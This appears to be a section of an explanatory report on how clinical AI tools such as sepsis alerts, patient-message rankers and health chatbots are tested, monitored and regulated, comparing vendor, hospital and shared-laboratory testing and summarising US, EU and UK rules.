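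Becker's Hospital Review's *Stanford wields a 'FURM' test on AI* reports that low-risk tools, such as transcription of online meetings, don't need a full assessment. Stanford also used a shorter review when it considered using GPT-4 to draft replies to portal messages. The team reviewed only the ethics before a pilot and didn't estimate usefulness. In hindsight, skipping that estimate looks doubtful. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) cites a study of a similar drafting tool that found no measurable reduction in workload.

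### Vendor, hospital or shared laboratory?

Everyone seems to agree that somebody should test these systems before patients depend on them. The disagreement is over who.

Vendors know the model best, can repair what they find, and can spread the cost over all their customers. But they also profit from a good test result. Epic reported far better figures for its first sepsis model than Michigan did, although Epic's figures for the second version held up. Even an honest vendor can't see how a particular hospital's data feed and staff will behave.

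Hospitals can see that, and several frameworks give them the final responsibility. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* says that a vendor may supply documents and updates, but the institution remains responsible for authorising local use. The systematic review *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* found repeated advice that hospitals or their governance panels should check outside algorithms themselves, including whether the training data were representative.

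Hospitals have limited capacity for this testing. Callahan and colleagues cite an estimate of more than $200,000 to integrate a single model into a workflow. Their team, at one of the best-resourced hospitals in the United States, had the staff for one assessment a month, with two under way at a time, which implies that each took about two months. Liu and colleagues note that clinicians with the right training are rare. Hospitals are also not fully independent testers, because managers who have paid for a system usually want it to work.

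The third option is a shared outside laboratory. Researchers at several US academic medical centres, Stanford included, have proposed a national network of them. Such a laboratory could afford skilled red-teamers and could pool patients from many hospitals, which may be the only practical way to measure performance in small groups. It would be independent if vendors didn't choose it and pay it. (The Stanford team hopes to offer its own services through the network, so it has an interest in the idea.)

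A laboratory can't test local conditions, though, and some of the worst failures have been local. An outside laboratory could have caught the image format mismatch that made the Toronto kidney model useless only if it had the hospital's new files. Four health systems needed four different thresholds for the same sepsis model. Outside testers also depend on vendors for access, and OpenEvidence set conditions on it.

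Liu and colleagues favour shared responsibility between developers and users. They argue that a hospital rarely needs to see a model's code, because it gets most of the benefit from submitting its own cases and reading the results. Vendors should provide a way to do this.

The most sensible way to divide the work is probably by type of test. Vendors would disclose versions and known faults and provide test access. Shared laboratories would do the red-teaming, counterfactual swaps and large subgroup comparisons, which don't need repeating at every hospital. Each hospital would still run its own silent trial and first release.

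Small hospitals almost have to divide testing this way. A hospital that receives 10,000 messages a year gets about 200 urgent ones, so it can't collect 300 in a year even if it reads every message. It would have to take the miss rate from a laboratory. But it could run the system silently for two weeks, on nearly 400 messages, to check that every message gets a score and that the highest-scoring tenth looks sensible to a nurse. A hospital that can't do this should probably wait to deploy the system until a similar hospital has run the same check.

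### What a change should trigger

The results apply only to the version the hospital tested. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* lists new versions, altered data feeds, new devices, shifts in the patient population and redesigned workflows as reasons to reassess, in proportion to the change. For the message ranker, that might mean:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model, or any edit to the prompt | The 300 urgent messages, every red-team case (including those that passed), the swaps, then a short silent run |
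| New record system or data feed | A check that each field arrives correctly, then a silent run |
| New clinic, language or age group | Replay and subgroup comparison on those patients |
| Fewer nurses, or new rules for who reads what | Simulation, then close monitoring |

A prompt edit deserves as much suspicion as a new model. In the DAS tests, a single added instruction cut some models' scores sharply.

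Testing both versions on the same 300 messages makes the comparison efficient, because only the messages whose result changed matter. Suppose the new version misses 12 urgent messages the old one caught, and catches 3 the old one missed. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. The hospital should keep the old version while it investigates.

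The hospital can respond to a change in the model only if it knows about the change. Patil and colleagues note that vendors of commercial models often don't disclose the exact version and may update it continuously. They recommend recording the vendor's version label and the dates of use, and keeping a sample of representative outputs. The hospital could also send the model the same hundred invented messages every night and compare the scores. Its contract should require the vendor to announce changes.

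### When the feedback dries up

Users' complaints are not enough to monitor a clinical AI tool, although they are the cheapest way to do it, as the experience of Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc in Brussels shows. The hospital put a language model assistant inside its health record, where clinicians use it mainly to find information, summarise records and draft notes. In a one-month pilot, 28 physicians had 482 conversations with it, and 64% of them used it daily. After the hospital opened it to everyone, 1,028 users had 14,910 conversations over five months, but the volume of voluntary feedback fell below that of the pilot.

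Griot and colleagues conclude that routine use makes people less likely to report problems, and that hospitals need automated monitoring as well as user feedback. Reports may also have fallen because the assistant had fewer faults by then. Feedback alone can't distinguish between these explanations, which is reason enough not to depend on it. Steady use doesn't show that the assistant was working well either, since the study deliberately measured adoption rather than patient outcomes or time saved.

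Monitoring often starts late. *State of the AI* describes a radiology group that began developing and deploying its own algorithms in 2019 but did not monitor them in earnest until spring 2024. *A framework for the oversight and local deployment* (Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues, 2022) observes that many hospital models have no monitoring plan that could detect a safety problem.

For the message ranker, software can check every day how many messages have no score, how long the urgent ones wait, and whether the scores have shifted. Once a month, someone should compare waiting times by language, age and other recorded characteristics.

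If nurses read every message above a fixed score, a shift in the scores can matter even when the messages are still ranked well. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* cites a study of four clinical AI systems in use, in which calibration got worse earlier and more consistently than the ability to rank patients. Reading the top tenth of messages instead of using a fixed score avoids this problem, but a tenth may be too few on a day with many urgent messages.

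Urgent messages that the system ranks too low are hard to find. If the system puts 95% of urgent messages in the top tenth, the other 90,000 messages each year contain about 100 urgent ones. A nurse who rereads 100 random low-ranked messages every week will find about six of these misses in a year. If the miss rate doubled, she would find about twelve, and it could take many months to be sure of the change. The hospital should therefore also review every low-ranked message whose sender went to an emergency department within two days. This review will find misses much faster, but it can't replace the random sample because it leaves out patients who went to another hospital or stayed at home.

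## What do regulators and accreditors require?

Regulators and accreditors require far less testing than the hospital in the last section chose to do on its message ranker. None of the main rules in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom requires clinicians to red-team a system before patients depend on it. Most provisions on checking for unequal treatment are vague, voluntary or not yet in force.

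| Rule | What it covers | Red-teaming | Results by patient group | Evidence from use | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device review (US) | Software that counts as a medical device | No general duty | Draft guidance asks for them | Varies with risk | Food and Drug Administration |
| HTI-1 (US) | Predictive tools supplied with certified health records | No | Developer discloses fairness information | Disclosure only | Certification bodies |
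| Section 1557 (US) | Decision tools used by federally funded providers and insurers | No | "Reasonable efforts" against discrimination | No | Health department's civil rights office |
| Joint Commission certification (US) | How a hospital manages AI (voluntary) | No set duty | Risk and bias assessment | Local monitoring | Joint Commission |
| AI Act (EU) | Medical devices that need outside review, from August 2028 | Must resist attacks, by any method | Where appropriate | Monitoring after sale | Private bodies that governments appoint |
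| Device regulations (UK) | Software that counts as a medical device | No general duty | No fixed duty | Monitoring after sale | Approved private bodies and the national regulator |

### Is the software a medical device?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale, but Congress exempted some decision-support software in 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions for the exemption:

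1. The software doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It works from medical information such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It makes recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. The professional can review the basis for each recommendation, and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

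Software must meet all four criteria to be exempt. Software that reads X-rays fails the first, and software that advises patients fails the third. A sepsis alert is a device because it gives a specific warning about an urgent decision, when staff have little time to check its reasoning. The message ranker is probably a device for the same reason. Vendors usually decide for themselves whether their software is exempt, so a mistaken or convenient interpretation of the criteria may go unnoticed.

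The FDA loosened its guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued a corrected version on 29 January. Under the 2022 guidance, software that gave a doctor one recommendation instead of a list of options generally counted as a device. The agency now doesn't intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies. In the FDA's examples, a small change to a product can bring it back under review.

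| FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules | FDA still treats as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts such an event in the next 24 hours |
| Summarises a radiologist's written findings and suggests a diagnosis | Also analyses the image |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Does the same for acute back pain after an injury |
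| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements |

A vendor can therefore avoid FDA review by dropping an input or predicting further into the future, even if doctors use the result in much the same way.

For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that vendors describe their data well enough for a doctor to judge whether it represents the doctor's own patients, including by sex and ethnicity. It also recommends that vendors report groups in which performance is untested or highly variable. In one of the agency's examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram counts as a device partly because its vendor doesn't disclose such details.

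In effect, the FDA accepts disclosure to doctors as a substitute for its own review. Disclosure works only if doctors read the information and can act on it. The agency recognises automation bias but treats it mainly as a problem in urgent decisions. Flawed advice also misled the physicians in the Pakistani trial, who were only working through written vignettes.

### Testing and updating a device

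To pass review, manufacturers of moderate-risk devices usually have to show that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. They can often do this with past records or images instead of a clinical trial.

The FDA's main guidance on testing AI devices is still a draft. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes a 67-page document that covers a product from design to use. Developers should validate performance across representative populations, address bias early and watch for declining performance after sale, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*. An FDA agenda puts the final version on its B-list of topics the agency will address if it has the resources. On 7 January 2026, the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, as Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on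 the Menu* (2026) reports.

The rules on updates are more developed. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets a manufacturer describe future changes in its original application, along with how it will test them and what risks they carry. Once the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one, as Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains. The plan resembles the retesting table for the message ranker, except that the manufacturer runs the tests.

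The FDA has no settled way to measure how AI-enabled medical devices perform in use. It asked the public for suggestions in September 2025 but said it wasn't setting new expectations, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025).

### The FDA's questions about generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, such as language models. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The paper would rank risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Independence ranges from giving information, through directing someone's action, to acting under supervision or alone, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion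 Paper* (2026).

Tests that expect one fixed output for each input may not suit a language model. According to Digital Health Insights, the paper's alternative is to treat the software somewhat like a person, requiring it to reach a baseline of competence and continuing to check it afterwards. This comparison could mislead regulators if the baseline resembles a licensing exam, which is a weaker test of a model than of a doctor.

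Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper doesn't settle which generative functions count as devices or how much testing each level of risk would need. The FDA makes clear that the device manufacturer must evaluate the finished product, even when another company supplies the underlying model. Model developers could voluntarily file information with the agency for manufacturers to cite.

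### Model cards in health records

A separate US rule, HTI-1, comes from ASTP/ONC, the office in the health department that certifies health record software. It requires developers to supply what the office calls a model card for each predictive tool they include. The card describes how the developer built, trained and validated the tool, so that users can judge whether it is fair, valid and safe. Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency* notes that certified software supports more than 96% of US hospitals.

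The duty took effect at the start of 2025. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026) explains that it applies to tools supplied as part of a certified record. It would therefore cover a sepsis score that came with the record but not a chatbot that a doctor opens in a browser. The duty sets no pass mark, so a developer can disclose a poor result and still comply.

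In December 2025 ASTP/ONC proposed to remove the model card requirement. The proposal, HTI-5, would also delete 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revise seven, Healthcare Dive reported. The office said the cards had shown no clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The cards may not help clinicians, who have little reason to open one during a visit, but they are more useful to a hospital choosing between products. Mondaq's *HHS Proposes Rule to Deregulate Health IT and Advance AI Interoperability* calls the requirements some of the only federal transparency safeguards for healthcare AI.

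HTI-5 was still a proposal in late August 2026. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ASTP/ONC Certification* advises developers not to remove their model cards before a final rule. If ASTP/ONC finalises the change, hospitals will have to ask for the information in those cards through their contracts.

### The duty to look for discrimination

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applied it to decision-support tools, and providers had to comply by 1 May 2025. According to McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*, the definition of a tool is broad enough to include methods that aren't automated, such as a paper flowchart. The duty falls on hospitals, other providers and insurers, not on the vendor.

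Under the rule in the Federal Register (2024), a hospital must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input. It must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. The rule doesn't prescribe subgroup comparisons, counterfactual swaps or any other test.

Checking a model's inputs will miss some bias, such as the racial gaps in chest X-ray models, which receive only an image. The duty to look for problems may not cover such a model, though the general ban on discrimination still does.

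Enforcement is uncertain. The HHS civil rights office investigates complaints under Section 1557, according to Leavitt Group's *HHS FAQs on Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Final Rule*. But patients are unlikely to complain about an AI score they never saw. The American College of Radiology said in 2025 that new priorities, a reorganisation and the removal of online compliance advice had made HHS's intentions less clear. There seems to be no public case yet against a hospital over an AI tool.

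### Certifying the hospital

On 17 September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group. It covers governance, privacy, data security, safety incident reporting, and assessment of risk and bias. Yoo, Ratican and colleagues point out in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that the guidance isn't binding.

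A voluntary certification followed in June 2026, according to Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026). Hospitals can apply even if the Joint Commission doesn't accredit them. Its five areas include reducing risk and bias and monitoring performance, so it could push a hospital to set up its own review process. But Hooper Lundy & Bookman explain that it doesn't evaluate individual AI products or particular uses of them. A certified hospital with a good review committee could therefore still be using a bad sepsis alert.

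### Europe's later deadline

The EU's AI Act is the broadest of these laws. It classes AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device already needs review by an outside body. Manufacturers will have to manage risks, check their data for bias, keep logs, provide for human oversight and show that the system is accurate and robust, including against deliberate attempts to manipulate it. Where appropriate, they will also have to report performance for specific patient groups in the instructions. EU device law already requires a clinical evaluation and monitoring after sale.

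The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, delayed these AI duties for medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. High-risk systems on a separate list, which the Act calls stand-alone, have until 2 December 2027. That list includes emergency patient triage, so some triage software may face the earlier date.

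Products already on the market have a grace period (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*) and come under the new duties only if their design changes significantly. This gives manufacturers a reason to sell a product before the deadline and then avoid changing it, which is a problem for software that needs regular repair.

The amending law also extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This makes it easier to test for bias using data on ethnicity and health, which European privacy law otherwise restricts. The change won't help where hospitals never collected the data.

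### Britain's commission and the AI Airlock

The UK hasn't passed an equivalent law. Its device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), applies general device rules to medical software. Since 2024 it has also run the AI Airlock, in which a few developers work with the regulator to find out what evidence suits products that don't fit the existing rules well. Taking part doesn't mean a product has been approved.

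In September 2025 the MHRA set up an advisory commission on AI in healthcare. It received 761 responses to a call for evidence, and 73% disagreed that the current framework is sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). People who answer such calls tend to have strong views, so the figure doesn't measure opinion across the health service.

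The commission published its final report on 10 September 2026. According to MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026), it recommends a staged rollout for new tools, continuous monitoring and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA. These recommendations are addressed to government and don't yet bind anyone. The staged rollout resembles the two-clinic release of the message ranker.

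### Chatbots, note drafters and agents

Some widely used systems fall largely outside the US rules. MedTech Dive reported in autumn 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, although millions of people already ask chatbots about their health.

**General chatbots.** The FDA's guidance treats software that gives patients medical recommendations as a device. But device status depends on intended use, and a developer can say its chatbot provides general information and isn't meant for diagnosis. The FDA also leaves low-risk wellness products alone, according to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* (2026). HTI-1 doesn't cover a chatbot outside the health record, and Section 1557 generally doesn't apply to a technology company that isn't a federally funded provider. So the developer of the product with the least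 clinical supervision may have the fewest duties. The EU requires developers of the most powerful general models to do adversarial testing, but it needn't cover whether a model misses emergencies such as an asthma attack.

A note drafter that only writes up a consultation makes no recommendation, so it will usually fall outside the FDA's device rules. If it also suggests a diagnosis, it has to meet the four conditions for decision support to stay outside them.

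An AI agent that fills in insurance forms is probably not a medical device, but one that chooses and orders treatment probably is. Many products will do both. According to Covington, the FDA has asked whether agents need extra evaluation but hasn't proposed separate rules for them.

### How much testing before sale?

The FDA received more than 500 comments on its discussion paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Business groups stress the harm that delay could cause. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two risk scales but warns that misjudged rules could keep useful tools from patients and discourage investment. The Chamber's members include device manufacturers and model developers, who would pay for the tests.

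Critics of the FDA's 2022 guidance on clinical decision support software, including the current chair of the Senate health committee, argued that the agency had added conditions Congress never wrote, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, presented the 2026 revision as a way to cut unnecessary regulation. The agency issued the revision without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for changes of that size.

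The UK commission argues most clearly for tighter control, though it focuses on how tools are introduced and what happens afterwards. The American Medical Association (AMA) wants oversight that increases with risk and protects patients while supporting innovation. Advice to patients is a strong candidate for extra testing because patients are less able than clinicians to recognise a mistake (*FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

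The FDA has asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for strong monitoring afterwards. There is a good case for this because some faults, like the image format mismatch in Toronto, appear only on a hospital's own data. But the monitoring must be able to detect harm. Voluntary feedback dwindled in Brussels, and even the Kenyan trial was too small to rule out rare injuries. Someone who stays at home on a chatbot's bad advice may never report it.

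The argument that testing delays useful products is also much weaker for some tests than for others. A randomised trial can take years, but automated attacks are quick and cheap, and a vendor can use past records to compare its product's performance across patient groups before it applies for clearance. Regulators could require these last two tests without delaying a useful product for long.

Formal rules may take a while. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the key guidance years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy case by case, accepting the first plans for future device changes as early as 2020. If that happens again, the first generative AI device to win clearance could set the testing standard for later ones.
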